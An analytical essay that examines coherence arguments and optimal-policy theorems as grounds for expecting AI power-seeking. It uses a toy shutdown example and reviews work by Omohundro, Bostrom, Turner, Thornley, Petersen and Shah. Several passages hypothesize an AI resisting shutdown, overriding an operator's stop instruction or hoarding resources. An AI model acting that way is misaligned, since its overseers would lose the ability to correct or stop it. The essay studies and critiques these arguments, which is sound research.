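# Coherence Arguments and Optimal-Policy Theorems as Reasons to Expect AI Power-Seeking

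## The two arguments and a small example for comparing them

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because of what it leads to. If the thesis is right, people can predict that a very capable AI system would try to keep running and to gain control over money, computers or whatever else helps, even if they don't know its goals. Writers on AI safety call this power-seeking, and they worry that an AI system would gain power at the expense of humans.

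Two arguments offer more than intuition to support this prediction. According to the coherence argument, an agent that avoids sure or needless losses must act as if it maximizes expected utility, and such an agent will want survival and resources. The optimal-policy argument uses theorems about a simple mathematical model of decision-making. In that model, keeping options open is best for most of the goals an agent could have. People often cite the two arguments together, but the arguments start from different assumptions, so a flaw in one isn't necessarily a flaw in the other.

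### Where the idea came from

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so any action that allows a shutdown scores very badly by its own standard. Omohundro therefore expected a sufficiently capable robot to resist shutdown. Space, time, free energy and matter would also help the robot, as they help with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, in print from February 2008), the paper behind the lecture, calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The prediction is about default behavior, so a chess robot whose builders had carefully trained it to accept shutdown would not refute it.

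The usual statement of instrumental convergence comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom calls some instrumental values convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these values. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the idea but finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge, and nobody would say that people who file tax returns to stay out of trouble have a drive to do it.

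Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. Such an agent has a reason to survive because, if it still exists later, it can act then to bring its goal about. An agent that cares about nothing beyond the next few seconds lacks this reason.

### The running example

In this example, an agent first chooses whether to stop or continue. If it stops, it enters a shutdown state, S. If it continues, it reaches a hub, H, where it issues command a, b or c, which takes it to state A, B or C respectively. Once the agent enters S, A, B or C, it stays there permanently.

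```
start --- stop -------> S   (permanent)
start --- continue ---> H --- a ---> A   (permanent)
                        H --- b ---> B   (permanent)
                        H --- c ---> C   (permanent)
```

After stopping, the agent can still issue a, b or c, but the commands have no effect. For most purposes this doesn't matter, but it does if an agent could care about the commands it issues as well as the state it ends up in.

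Both arguments need a way to describe what the agent wants. The coherence argument starts with preferences, which are rankings of one option against another. Suppose the agent prefers A to S, S to B, and B to C. A utility function represents this ranking by giving higher numbers to better outcomes, such as 4 for A, 3 for S, 2 for B and 1 for C. With these numbers, the agent continues and issues command a.

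Utilities are numbers rather than just a ranking because outcomes are often uncertain. A lottery, in this literature, is any option that leads to several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose command a were faulty and took the agent to A only 70% of the time, and to C otherwise. The expected utility of that lottery is the average of the two utilities weighted by probability, which is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. Stopping gives 3 for certain, so an agent that maximizes expected utility still continues. If the command worked only 60% of the time, the expected utility would drop to 2.8 and the agent would stop, so the ranking alone could not have settled either case.

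The optimal-policy theorems describe the same example as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the chances of moving from one state to another under each action. A policy is a rule for acting, such as "continue, then issue a". A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there, whereas the utilities above score only how things turn out. The rewards for A, S, B and C are the same four numbers as before, and the rewards for the starting state and H are 0.

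Rewards that continue forever add up to infinity unless later ones count for less. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is the factor by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. At γ = 0.9, stopping is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 and so on, which comes to 27. Continuing earns nothing at H and then 4 at every step from the second onward, for a total of 32.4. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats for the given reward function and discount rate, so here the optimal policy is to continue and issue a. With the same rewards but γ = 0.5, stopping is worth 3 and continuing is worth 2, so stopping is optimal. The two totals are equal at γ = 0.75.

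### The coherence argument, premise by premise

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, reconstructed the argument in steps so as to examine it. With Omohundro's ending attached, it runs roughly like this:

1. If an agent does not act as if it maximizes expected utility, then in at least some situations it will do worse, by its own lights, than it could have done.
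2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid choices that are predictably worse by its own lights.
3. So advanced AI will act, at least roughly, as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. For almost any utility function, survival and resources raise expected utility.
5. So advanced AI will, by default, seek survival and resources.

Grace's version ends instead with the claims that maximizing expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal, and that a very competent pursuer of goals is dangerous to the extent that its goals might not match human ones. Both versions need a further claim about goals after step 3.

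**Premise 1** is the mathematical part of the argument. Omohundro gives the example of a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. In the running example, suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a trader sells tickets that fix where the agent ends up. The agent starts with a ticket for C. It pays one coin to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has its original ticket and three fewer coins. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump.

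But avoiding circular preferences is only part of what expected-utility maximization requires, so the argument also depends on whether the threat of loss compels an agent to meet the other requirements. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report that critics find the connection less straightforward than simple versions of the argument assume.

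**Premise 2** is a forecast about real systems, so we need to check what would remove the losses. Grace lists three routes: the agent might reform its own preferences, the process that produces the agent might favour coherent ones, or coherent agents might outcompete the others. Omohundro puts most weight on the first. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas an AI system examining its own design could look for every possible weakness and fix those that don't require too many resources.

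Bostrom expects convergence on survival and resources, but he is less convinced by this step. He points out that an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability has little to lose if it doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers or refuses to bet, and it may save effort by not correcting those beliefs. His point concerns beliefs, but it also applies to the trader with the tickets, since an agent with circular preferences keeps its coins if no trader ever turns up.

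The conclusion about power depends mostly on **Premise 4**, which is the easiest premise to overlook. In the example, coherence rules out only the circle of preferences. There are 24 ways to rank S, A, B and C without ties, and the trader cannot pump an agent with any of them. Six of those rankings put S at the top. An agent with one of these six stops at once, loses nothing by its own lights, and is coherent. Even *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that defends the move to expected utility, states explicitly that coherence leaves open which things to value and how much.

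In the lecture, Omohundro supports "almost any" with the chess robot example and the general usefulness of matter and energy. This argument is plausible, but it includes no way of counting goals. Bales and colleagues mention an obvious exception, the goal of doing nothing.

### The optimal-policy argument, premise by premise

A way of counting is what Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supply. They fix an environment, vary the reward function, and prove which actions are optimal for most of the variations. Their result about shutdown, extended to real AI systems, gives the following argument:

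1. A finite MDP describes the agent's situation, and shutdown is one permanent state among several that the agent could end up in.
2. Take any reward function and reshuffle which states receive which rewards. If the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown as favour shutdown.
3. An agent that has shut down cannot get anywhere else. So, for most reward functions in this sense, the optimal policy avoids shutdown.
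4. Advanced AI will act roughly as an optimal policy would, and its reward function will not be one of the exceptions.
5. So advanced AI will probably avoid shutdown.

Steps 2 and 3 are mathematics. Step 1 is a description that needs to be justified in each case, and step 4 is a forecast.

In the running example, assigning the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four permanent states in every possible order, with H and the starting state kept at 0, gives 24 reward functions. An agent with γ = 0.9 does best by continuing in the 18 where A, B or C has the reward of 4, and by stopping in the six where S has it. Turner and colleagues call the full set of reshuffled reward functions an orbit, and their orbit also reshuffles the rewards of H and the starting state. The share in favour of continuing is still three quarters if the agent maximises its long-run average reward, because it visits those two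 states at most once and their rewards don't affect that average.

The same paper defines a measure called POWER, which is roughly the best result an agent could achieve from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, H has more POWER than S because from H the agent can pick the best of three permanent states.

A reader can check **premise 1** by looking at how the model represents shutdown and what kind of goal it assumes the agent has. The example stipulates that shutdown is a single state, S, and representing it as five separate permanent states would give a different count. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that theorems of this type make fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goal, in particular that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards which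 arrive separately at each moment. A goal such as "obey the first instruction I was given" does not obviously fit that assumption.

Premise 2 assumes a long time horizon, because the shutdown result concerns long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. With the original rewards and γ = 0.5, the agent in the example stops even though A is the best state available. Applying the result to a particular AI system therefore requires some evidence about how far ahead that system looks.

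**Premise 4** goes beyond anything Turner and colleagues prove, as they acknowledge. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over, and that some reshuffled versions of a reward function may be likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good one. Three quarters is a proportion of reward functions, and it is a probability about a particular system only if the system is equally likely to end up with each of them. Nobody designs AI systems by shuffling rewards at random. However, Turner and colleagues also warn that designers may struggle to find a reward function that avoids bad incentives, even when they try.

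### Three claims about power

Even a reader who accepts both arguments in full should be careful about what has followed from them. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the case for AI catastrophe, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: there are things, such as power, that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
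- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's statement moves from the first claim to the second within one sentence. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help him with many projects, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

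In the running example, reaching H is useful to any agent whose favourite permanent state is A, B or C. Suppose a human operator has told the agent to stop, so that it can continue only by overriding the instruction. With the original utilities of 4 for A and 3 for S, the agent continues if overriding the operator doesn't reduce its utility. If its utility function subtracts 2 for overriding, continuing is worth only 2, which is less than the 3 for S, so the agent stops. H is still as useful for reaching A as before, but whether the agent goes there depends on everything else it cares about, and how much.

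Defenders of either argument have a reply to the bank robbery example. A utility function is supposed to cover everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, and so is a reward function in the theorems. If continuing is best according to the complete function, the agent has no other goal that could outweigh it. But we would still need to know what the complete function of an actual AI system contains, and we can't learn that from coherence or from a count of reward functions.

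The third claim has even less support. The example has no bearing on it, because it contains nobody to disempower apart from the operator just added, and A, B and C could be things as ordinary as parking spaces. Turner and colleagues prove nothing about it either, and only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

Bostrom gives an informal reason to take the possibility seriously: a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recount them. Each recount adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as it has nothing better to do and can use the resources without giving up anything it cares about. The argument depends on that last condition, because an agent that placed even a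 small value on leaving people's property alone would at some point find another recount not worth it.

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but says two more conditions must hold before the claim supports a forecast of catastrophe. The first is that it is hard to be very confident, before releasing a new system, that training has removed its tendency to seek power. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities that values power as a means is a catastrophic danger, whether because it would succeed in taking control from humans, because its final goals would be terrible for them, or because the best route to power would involve harming them. Neither the coherence argument nor the optimal-policy theorems address these conditions, so anyone who predicts disaster from either argument needs separate evidence for both conditions.

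## Checking whether avoiding losses requires expected-utility maximization

Premise 1 of the coherence argument links avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility. Its defenders rely on money pumps and theorems from decision theory. These rule out some kinds of preferences, but to establish the premise, they must rule out every kind that a utility function can't describe.

### What money pumps rule out

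In the running example, an agent with circular preferences trades C for B, B for A, and A for C, and the trader charges it one coin per swap. If the agent starts with ten coins, it ends up with C again and only seven coins, though it could have kept all ten by refusing every offer. Decision theorists call its strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

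The trader doesn't need to charge for every swap. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes a diner with circular preferences among pizza toppings who pays a penny for the first swap, accepts two more for free, and ends up with the original slice. The penny can stand for anything useful the diner gave up, such as time.

This pump works on an agent that considers one offer at a time. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance. It can predict that if it ever holds A, it will pay to swap A for C, so accepting the second offer would leave it with C and seven coins. Refusing would leave it with B and nine coins, which it prefers. It therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with something it prefers to what it had at the start. Its preferences are still circular, but this trader can't exploit them to take all its money. A more convincing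 pump has to work even on an agent that knows all the offers in advance. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the main attempt to build such pumps.

Expected-utility maximization also requires consistent trade-offs. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples. She gave 4 apples for each orange she received but got only 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she gave up, so no fixed exchange rate is consistent with all her trades. If she wants more of each fruit, she can avoid losses like this only by trading as if each fruit had a fixed value relative to the others.

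His case about probabilities adapts the Allais paradox, a finding from experiments on human choice. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. In the running example, the agent prefers going to S for certain to a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. But it prefers a 45% chance of A to a 50% chance of S, where the alternative outcome is C in both lotteries.

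A trader shows this agent a switch set to "S" and announces a coin flip. On heads the agent goes to C, and on tails it gets whatever the switch shows. Before the flip, the agent pays a coin to move the switch from S to the lottery. If the flip comes up tails, it pays another coin to move the switch back. It ends up either in S and two coins poorer or in C and one coin poorer, so either way it should have left the switch alone. No utility function u fits these preferences. The agent's preference for S after tails requires u(S) > 0.9u(A) + 0.1u(C). Its preference for the lottery before the flip requires 0.45u(A) + 0.55u(C) > 0.5u(S) + 0.5u(C), which simplifies to 0.9u(A) + 0.1u(C) > u(S). Foresight helps here too, since an agent that expected to make the second payment would have no reason to make the first.

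Yudkowsky concedes in a note that none of these demonstrations is a proof. He calls them intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the theorem itself. Omohundro was more confident. In his lecture, he presented the expected utility theorem of economics as showing that an agent must maximize expected utility or be open to exploitation. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he had already tried to derive that theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticizes Omohundro for assuming that AI systems will turn themselves into maximizers, accepts his account of what the theorem proves.

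### What the theorems assume and conclude

That account is wrong. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none showing that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy.

The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns an agent's preferences over lotteries with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

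- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead. The agent with the switch breaks this axiom.
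- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. The faulty command a was better than S when it worked 70% of the time and worse when it worked 60% of the time.

An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The theorem proves only this equivalence. It does not involve traders, losses or dominated strategies, and it leaves open whether an agent that breaks an axiom is worse off as a result.

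Savage's theorem has the same form, but it derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences instead of taking them as given. That makes it more realistic, because agents rarely know the chances they face. However, Savage also starts from axioms, including one that requires a complete ranking, and his conclusion isn't about losses either.

Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. Suppose the agent in the running example doesn't know whether the wiring is normal or commands a and c have been switched. With the original utilities, issuing a has utility 4 under normal wiring and 1 under switched wiring, while issuing c has utility 1 and 4. Issuing b has utility 2 either way, and stopping has utility 3 either way. Stopping therefore dominates issuing b, and b is not the best choice at any probability of normal wiring. Issuing c is best when that probability is below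 one third, stopping is best between one third and two thirds, and issuing a is best above two thirds. In general, according to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances.

This is close to what the coherence argument requires, but the example began with the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, which already rank every outcome. Wald's theorem likewise assumes complete and transitive preferences. So it supports only the claim that an agent with such preferences acts as if it maximizes expected utility if it avoids dominated strategies. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can't rank some of its options.

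The first forum replies to Thornley disputed his title. One commenter called it straightforwardly wrong, since the theorems exist and clearly bear on coherence, and compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. The commenter also doubted that anyone believed the claim Thornley was attacking, and argued that a powerful AI system might violate the axioms only in a situation that never comes up, and be just as dangerous. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim than the commenter supposed, namely that every agent that isn't a maximizer pursues a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

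The commenter has a point about the word "theorem", and a looser definition would let all these results count as coherence theorems. That doesn't fix Premise 1, which would still depend on assuming completeness, and the theorems don't justify that assumption. The commenter made a better challenge in the same reply, asking Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and useful system whose preferences are incomplete without being silly. Thornley said he was working on it, and he later answered with proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown.

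### A pump against incomplete preferences

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it must always choose. An agent with a ticket for A that is offered B must either swap or not, but its choice need not reveal a preference or indifference. It can lack a preference either because it is indifferent or because its preferences are incomplete, and adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it will prefer A plus one coin to B. If its preferences are incomplete, it may still have no preference after the coin is added. For example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be unable to rank them, and may still be unable to after a dollar is added to the egg.

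Now suppose the agent prefers A to A-minus, which is A with one coin missing, but can't rank B against either. No utility function describes these preferences. If we treated the lack of a ranking as a tie, B would have the same utility as both A and A-minus, even though the agent prefers A to A-minus.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for this kind of agent in 1997. The trader offers B for A, and then A-minus for B:

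```
A --- keep ----------------------> A
  --- swap ---> B --- keep ------> B
                  --- swap ------> A-minus
```

The agent may accept the first swap, because it doesn't prefer A to B, and the second, because it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. If it accepts both, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A. But its preferences don't compel it to accept either swap, whereas an agent with circular preferences that takes one offer at a time wants every swap it makes. Decision theorists call a pump like Chang's non-forcing.

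Thornley proposes that an agent can protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it passed up earlier. An agent that has given up A for B remembers A, so it refuses A-minus and keeps B. Its preferences allow this, and they would also have allowed it to keep A in the first place.

Thornley shows that the rule can never force the agent to choose an option it likes less, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance what it will be offered. Suppose the agent gives up A and then faces a choice between X and Y. The rule could force a worse choice only if it ruled out X for being worse than A and left Y, which is worse than X. By transitivity, Y would then be worse than A too, so an agent that looked ahead would see that both options were worse than A and would not have given A up.

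Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which incomplete preferences do force the agent to take a loss at some step. It depends on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once A is gone, then, its earlier availability can't count against taking A-minus. The mistake must therefore have come earlier, when the agent gave up A, and Gustafsson uses this inference to build his pump.

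The disagreement is therefore about whether past options may matter. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and philosophers can reasonably defend separability as an answer. The coherence argument is a forecast, so it works only if advanced AI systems actually ignore the options they have passed up. Thornley sees no reason to expect this when remembering them is so easy. Bales (2023), however, suspects in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, although he doesn't develop the argument.

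Gustafsson also uses money pumps to defend the other three axioms, but there he takes completeness for granted, so doubts about completeness extend to those arguments.

### Whether an agent would fill in its own gaps

An agent can also lose by missing a gain. Suppose the trader offers B for A, and then A-plus for B, where A-plus is A with an extra coin. An agent that swaps only for things it strictly prefers refuses the first offer, because it doesn't prefer B to A, and so never gets the coin. John Wentworth used to defend such agents but changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such an agent has a reason to complete its preferences.

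Their example is two friends who share a pizza and change its topping only if both like the new one better. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. But if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by switching to anchovy first, John vetoes the first switch and David vetoes the second. Both could gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

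How many vetoes they should give up depends on how often each offer comes, so Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide. Suppose the agent in the running example has a 60% chance of holding A and being offered B, a 30% chance of holding B and being offered A-plus, and a 10% chance of getting no offer. If it refuses every offer, it ends up with A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time. If it instead flips a coin beforehand to decide whether to trade A for B, and commits to always trading B for A-plus, it ends up with A, B and A-plus 30% of the time each. Its chance of B is unchanged, and half of its chance of A has become a chance of A-plus.

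Wentworth and Lorell argue that an improvement like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. They conclude that an agent will keep filling the gaps in its preferences until a utility function describes what it does. They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. The most important is that the agent thinks about the future when it makes the commitment but not when it trades.

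In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley presented that weak point as a dilemma. If the agent can see ahead, it can compare whole series of trades, reject any series that is worse than another available one, and choose freely among the rest. It then rejects keeping A, because swapping twice to get A-plus is better, and it needs no commitment to get that benefit. If the agent can't see ahead, it never learns that it missed a coin, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

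This leaves the case where someone who can see ahead chooses the preferences of an agent that can't. Thornley accepts that the argument has some force in this case, which is the most relevant to AI because a training process can respond to losses that the system never notices. Even so, filling in a gap in the agent's preferences doesn't always help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that giving up A for B leads to A-plus, and a 50% chance that giving up B for A leads to B-plus. An agent that picks A with probability p, and otherwise B, misses a gain with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Completing the agent's preferences reduces its losses only if some trades are more likely than others. Developers could also keep the gaps on purpose.

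Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades will come, and that this problem doesn't show up in small decision trees. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the uncertainty as a lottery. If swapping A for B brings a 50% chance of being offered A-plus, and the agent would accept that offer, then the swap gives it an even chance of ending up with A-plus or B. Whether the agent prefers that lottery to A, prefers A to the lottery, or can't rank them, it doesn't have to choose an option it considers worse.

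### Petersen's theorems and the dispute about behavior

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes this defense. His standard is that an agent must never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it. Under his rule, dynamic strong maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from its current position and picks any that none of the others beat at an earlier point. He proves that agents who plan ahead with this rule meet the standard, with or without uncertainty, if their preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The proofs cover finite decision trees of any size. This refutes the general claim that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing utility. Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion holds only for agents that trade in the shortsighted way they describe.

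But such agents might come to act as if their preferences were complete. An agent that has swapped A for B will reliably refuse A-minus, and an observer who missed the swap might conclude that it prefers B to A-minus. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* asked whether each choice adds another preference, so that the gaps in the agent's preferences close over time. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

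He argues that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. A further choice can distinguish being unable to rank two options from being indifferent between them. If we describe the agent as indifferent between A-plus and B, we have to predict that it will take B-plus over A-plus, since B-plus is better than B. But the agent has no such preference and may well take A-plus.

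Some trammelling can occur when the agent faces options it had never thought of, but Petersen proves that it is limited. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as the versions of A and the versions of B, and the agent can rank all the options within each group but none across groups. Then the best option in each group always remains open to it. The proof does not cover chance events, and Petersen offers only a conceptual argument for choices the agent foresees.

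Wentworth didn't dispute the proofs but objected that they address the wrong question. He argued that if an agent picks arbitrarily between a plan to shut down and a plan to keep running, and then sticks to its choice, half the time we may get an agent that prevents its operators from shutting it down. It would be little comfort that nobody could have predicted its choice. Petersen replied that the gap matters earlier, when the agent considers whether to interfere with the shutdown button, because an agent with no preference between the two outcomes has no reason to make either more likely. He agreed that the gap isn't enough, and that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to secure the right behavior.

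By the end of the exchange they had a clearer test. Wentworth wanted to see an agent refuse to give anything up to cause or prevent its own shutdown, while still working for better results in each case. Petersen's theorems show that avoiding losses doesn't stop an agent from behaving this way, but they don't establish that it would.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation at all

Bales also challenges Premise 2, the forecast about real systems, because he doubts that advanced AI would avoid all exploitation. He finds a gap in Premise 1 as well, unrelated to completeness.

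That gap concerns the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to S and S to C, but would take S over any gamble that includes even a tiny chance of C. It will then pay a coin to remove a 10% risk of C from a gamble on A, and the same amount to remove a risk of 0.1% or 0.0001%. The agent gets something for its coin each time, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, though it looks extravagant. Bales knows of no money pump that would guarantee a loss here. He adds that a sophisticated system might behave this way, for instance if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

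He argues that full immunity to exploitation may not be worth the effort. Like Bostrom, he points out that a flaw does no harm until something exploits it, which requires knowing about the flaw and being able to offer the right trades. Satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an AI system from someone who lies to it, threatens it or knows more about the stock market. The work of removing every flaw could instead go into other improvements, such as better financial reasoning. Computing expected utilities exactly is also intractable for an agent that describes the world in much detail.

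An AI system with circular preferences might even have a reason not to correct them in a successor it builds. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it breaks the circle by giving the successor a preference for A over C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which is paying for a worse outcome by the original system's preferences.

Bales also points to company boards, where majority voting can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards have kept using majority voting under strong commercial pressure. He calls this evidence suggestive at best, and boards are very different from AI systems, but it does show that a circular preference can survive competition when nobody can profit from it.

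Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that a very capable system may still look coherent to humans because they can't spot the mistakes it makes. This is a reasonable defense of using expected utility as an approximation. It doesn't justify assuming completeness, though, because an agent with gaps in its preferences may not be making any mistake.

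Bales settles on a weaker version of the premise, that pressure against exploitation will probably push advanced AI closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that it often meets and where somebody might really exploit it. The strength of that pressure depends on how developers build the system, so a claim about a particular system should include some evidence of how strong the pressure is.

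### What survives without completeness

If we drop the completeness assumption, the case against circular preferences mostly still holds, because an agent that trades around a circle of strict preferences loses money whether or not it can rank everything else. But a single utility function no longer describes the agent. Petersen uses a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley to describe an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, each paired with its own probabilities. The agent prefers one option to another only when that option has higher expected utility under every pair in the set.

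We can still make some predictions about such an agent. Suppose that in the running example it prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank S against any of them. It will never continue and then issue b or c, since it could have issued a. But it may either stop or continue to A, since neither choice leaves it with an outcome it likes less than one it could have had. If it preferred A to S, it would continue, even if it couldn't rank some other pair, such as B and C. So incompleteness weakens the prediction of power-seeking only if the agent can't rank shutdown against the best outcome it could get by avoiding shutdown.

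If an agent can't rank S against A, extra resources may not change its choice. It may still be unable to rank them when A comes with an extra coin, or with ten. By contrast, an agent with the original utilities of 4 for A and 3 for S, which would rather stop than override its operator because overriding subtracts 2, will override once A's utility rises above 5. The argument that nearly every goal favors more resources assumes that the agent weighs those resources against being shut down, and avoiding losses doesn't require it to.

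## Identifying what the agent's goals are about

Even if an agent has no gaps in its preferences, so that a utility function describes it, we can't predict much until we know what the function assigns numbers to. In the running example, it assigns them to S, A, B and C, the states where the agent can end up. It could instead assign them to complete histories, including every command the agent issued on the way. The choice between states and histories can make the tendency to seek power much stronger, or remove it.

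### A utility function for any behavior

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) shows that every policy maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on histories and actions. For a given policy, Shah's function U(h, a) is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and any deviation lowers its total.

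In the running example, the function gives the policy "stop, then issue b" a total of 2, with 1 for stopping at the start and 1 for issuing b afterwards, even though b has no effect because the agent has already stopped. Stopping and then issuing c gets a total of 1. Continuing gets 0 at the first step and at most 1 at the second. The agent's best policy under this function is therefore to shut down and then issue a useless command.

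The recipe needs a correction if some actions end the run early. Suppose a stopped agent issues no more commands, while an agent that reaches H issues two more. If the policy prescribes stopping, an agent that stops scores 1. An agent that continues instead can score 2 by following the policy from H onward, so the function gives it an unintended reason to avoid shutdown. A researcher who had used the same construction in an earlier paper pointed this out to Shah and supplied the fix, which is to assign zero to every action after the first departure from the policy. Shah had been assuming a run that never ends, where he thinks either version works.

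Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both are coherent, and nobody can exploit them, because neither has preferences about anything a trader could take away. One reader objected that a twitching robot might still be dangerous, because it might gather resources to keep itself in repair so that it could go on twitching. Shah agreed that this would be true of a robot trying to twitch as much as possible, but his robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors. If that robot breaks down, the recipe produces a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at that moment.

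The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule out these cases. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, so if the world is deterministic and we see only which history the agent picks, the only real constraint left is transitivity. We can always satisfy that by ranking the chosen history above the others. Shah accepts that the theorem rules out more when we also know what the agent would do in other situations, but he doesn't think this lets us infer goals from coherence.

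Grace notes that others had made the basic observation before Shah. It breaks the link between steps 3 and 4 of the coherence argument. Step 3 is that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, but if any utility function counts, so does a rock. Step 4 is that almost any utility function favors survival and resources, which is plausible only for functions about how the world turns out. As Shah points out, Omohundro made that restriction from the start, because *The Basic AI Drives* defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. His argument therefore assumes such goals, and coherence doesn't imply that an agent has them.

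### Whether the strange cases matter

Shah argues that a twitching robot could be intelligent, at least in principle. Part of the robot might predict the future very accurately and know how to change it, but have no influence on what the robot does. He wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about people and what they build, and he is disputing the claim that we can infer goals from intelligence alone.

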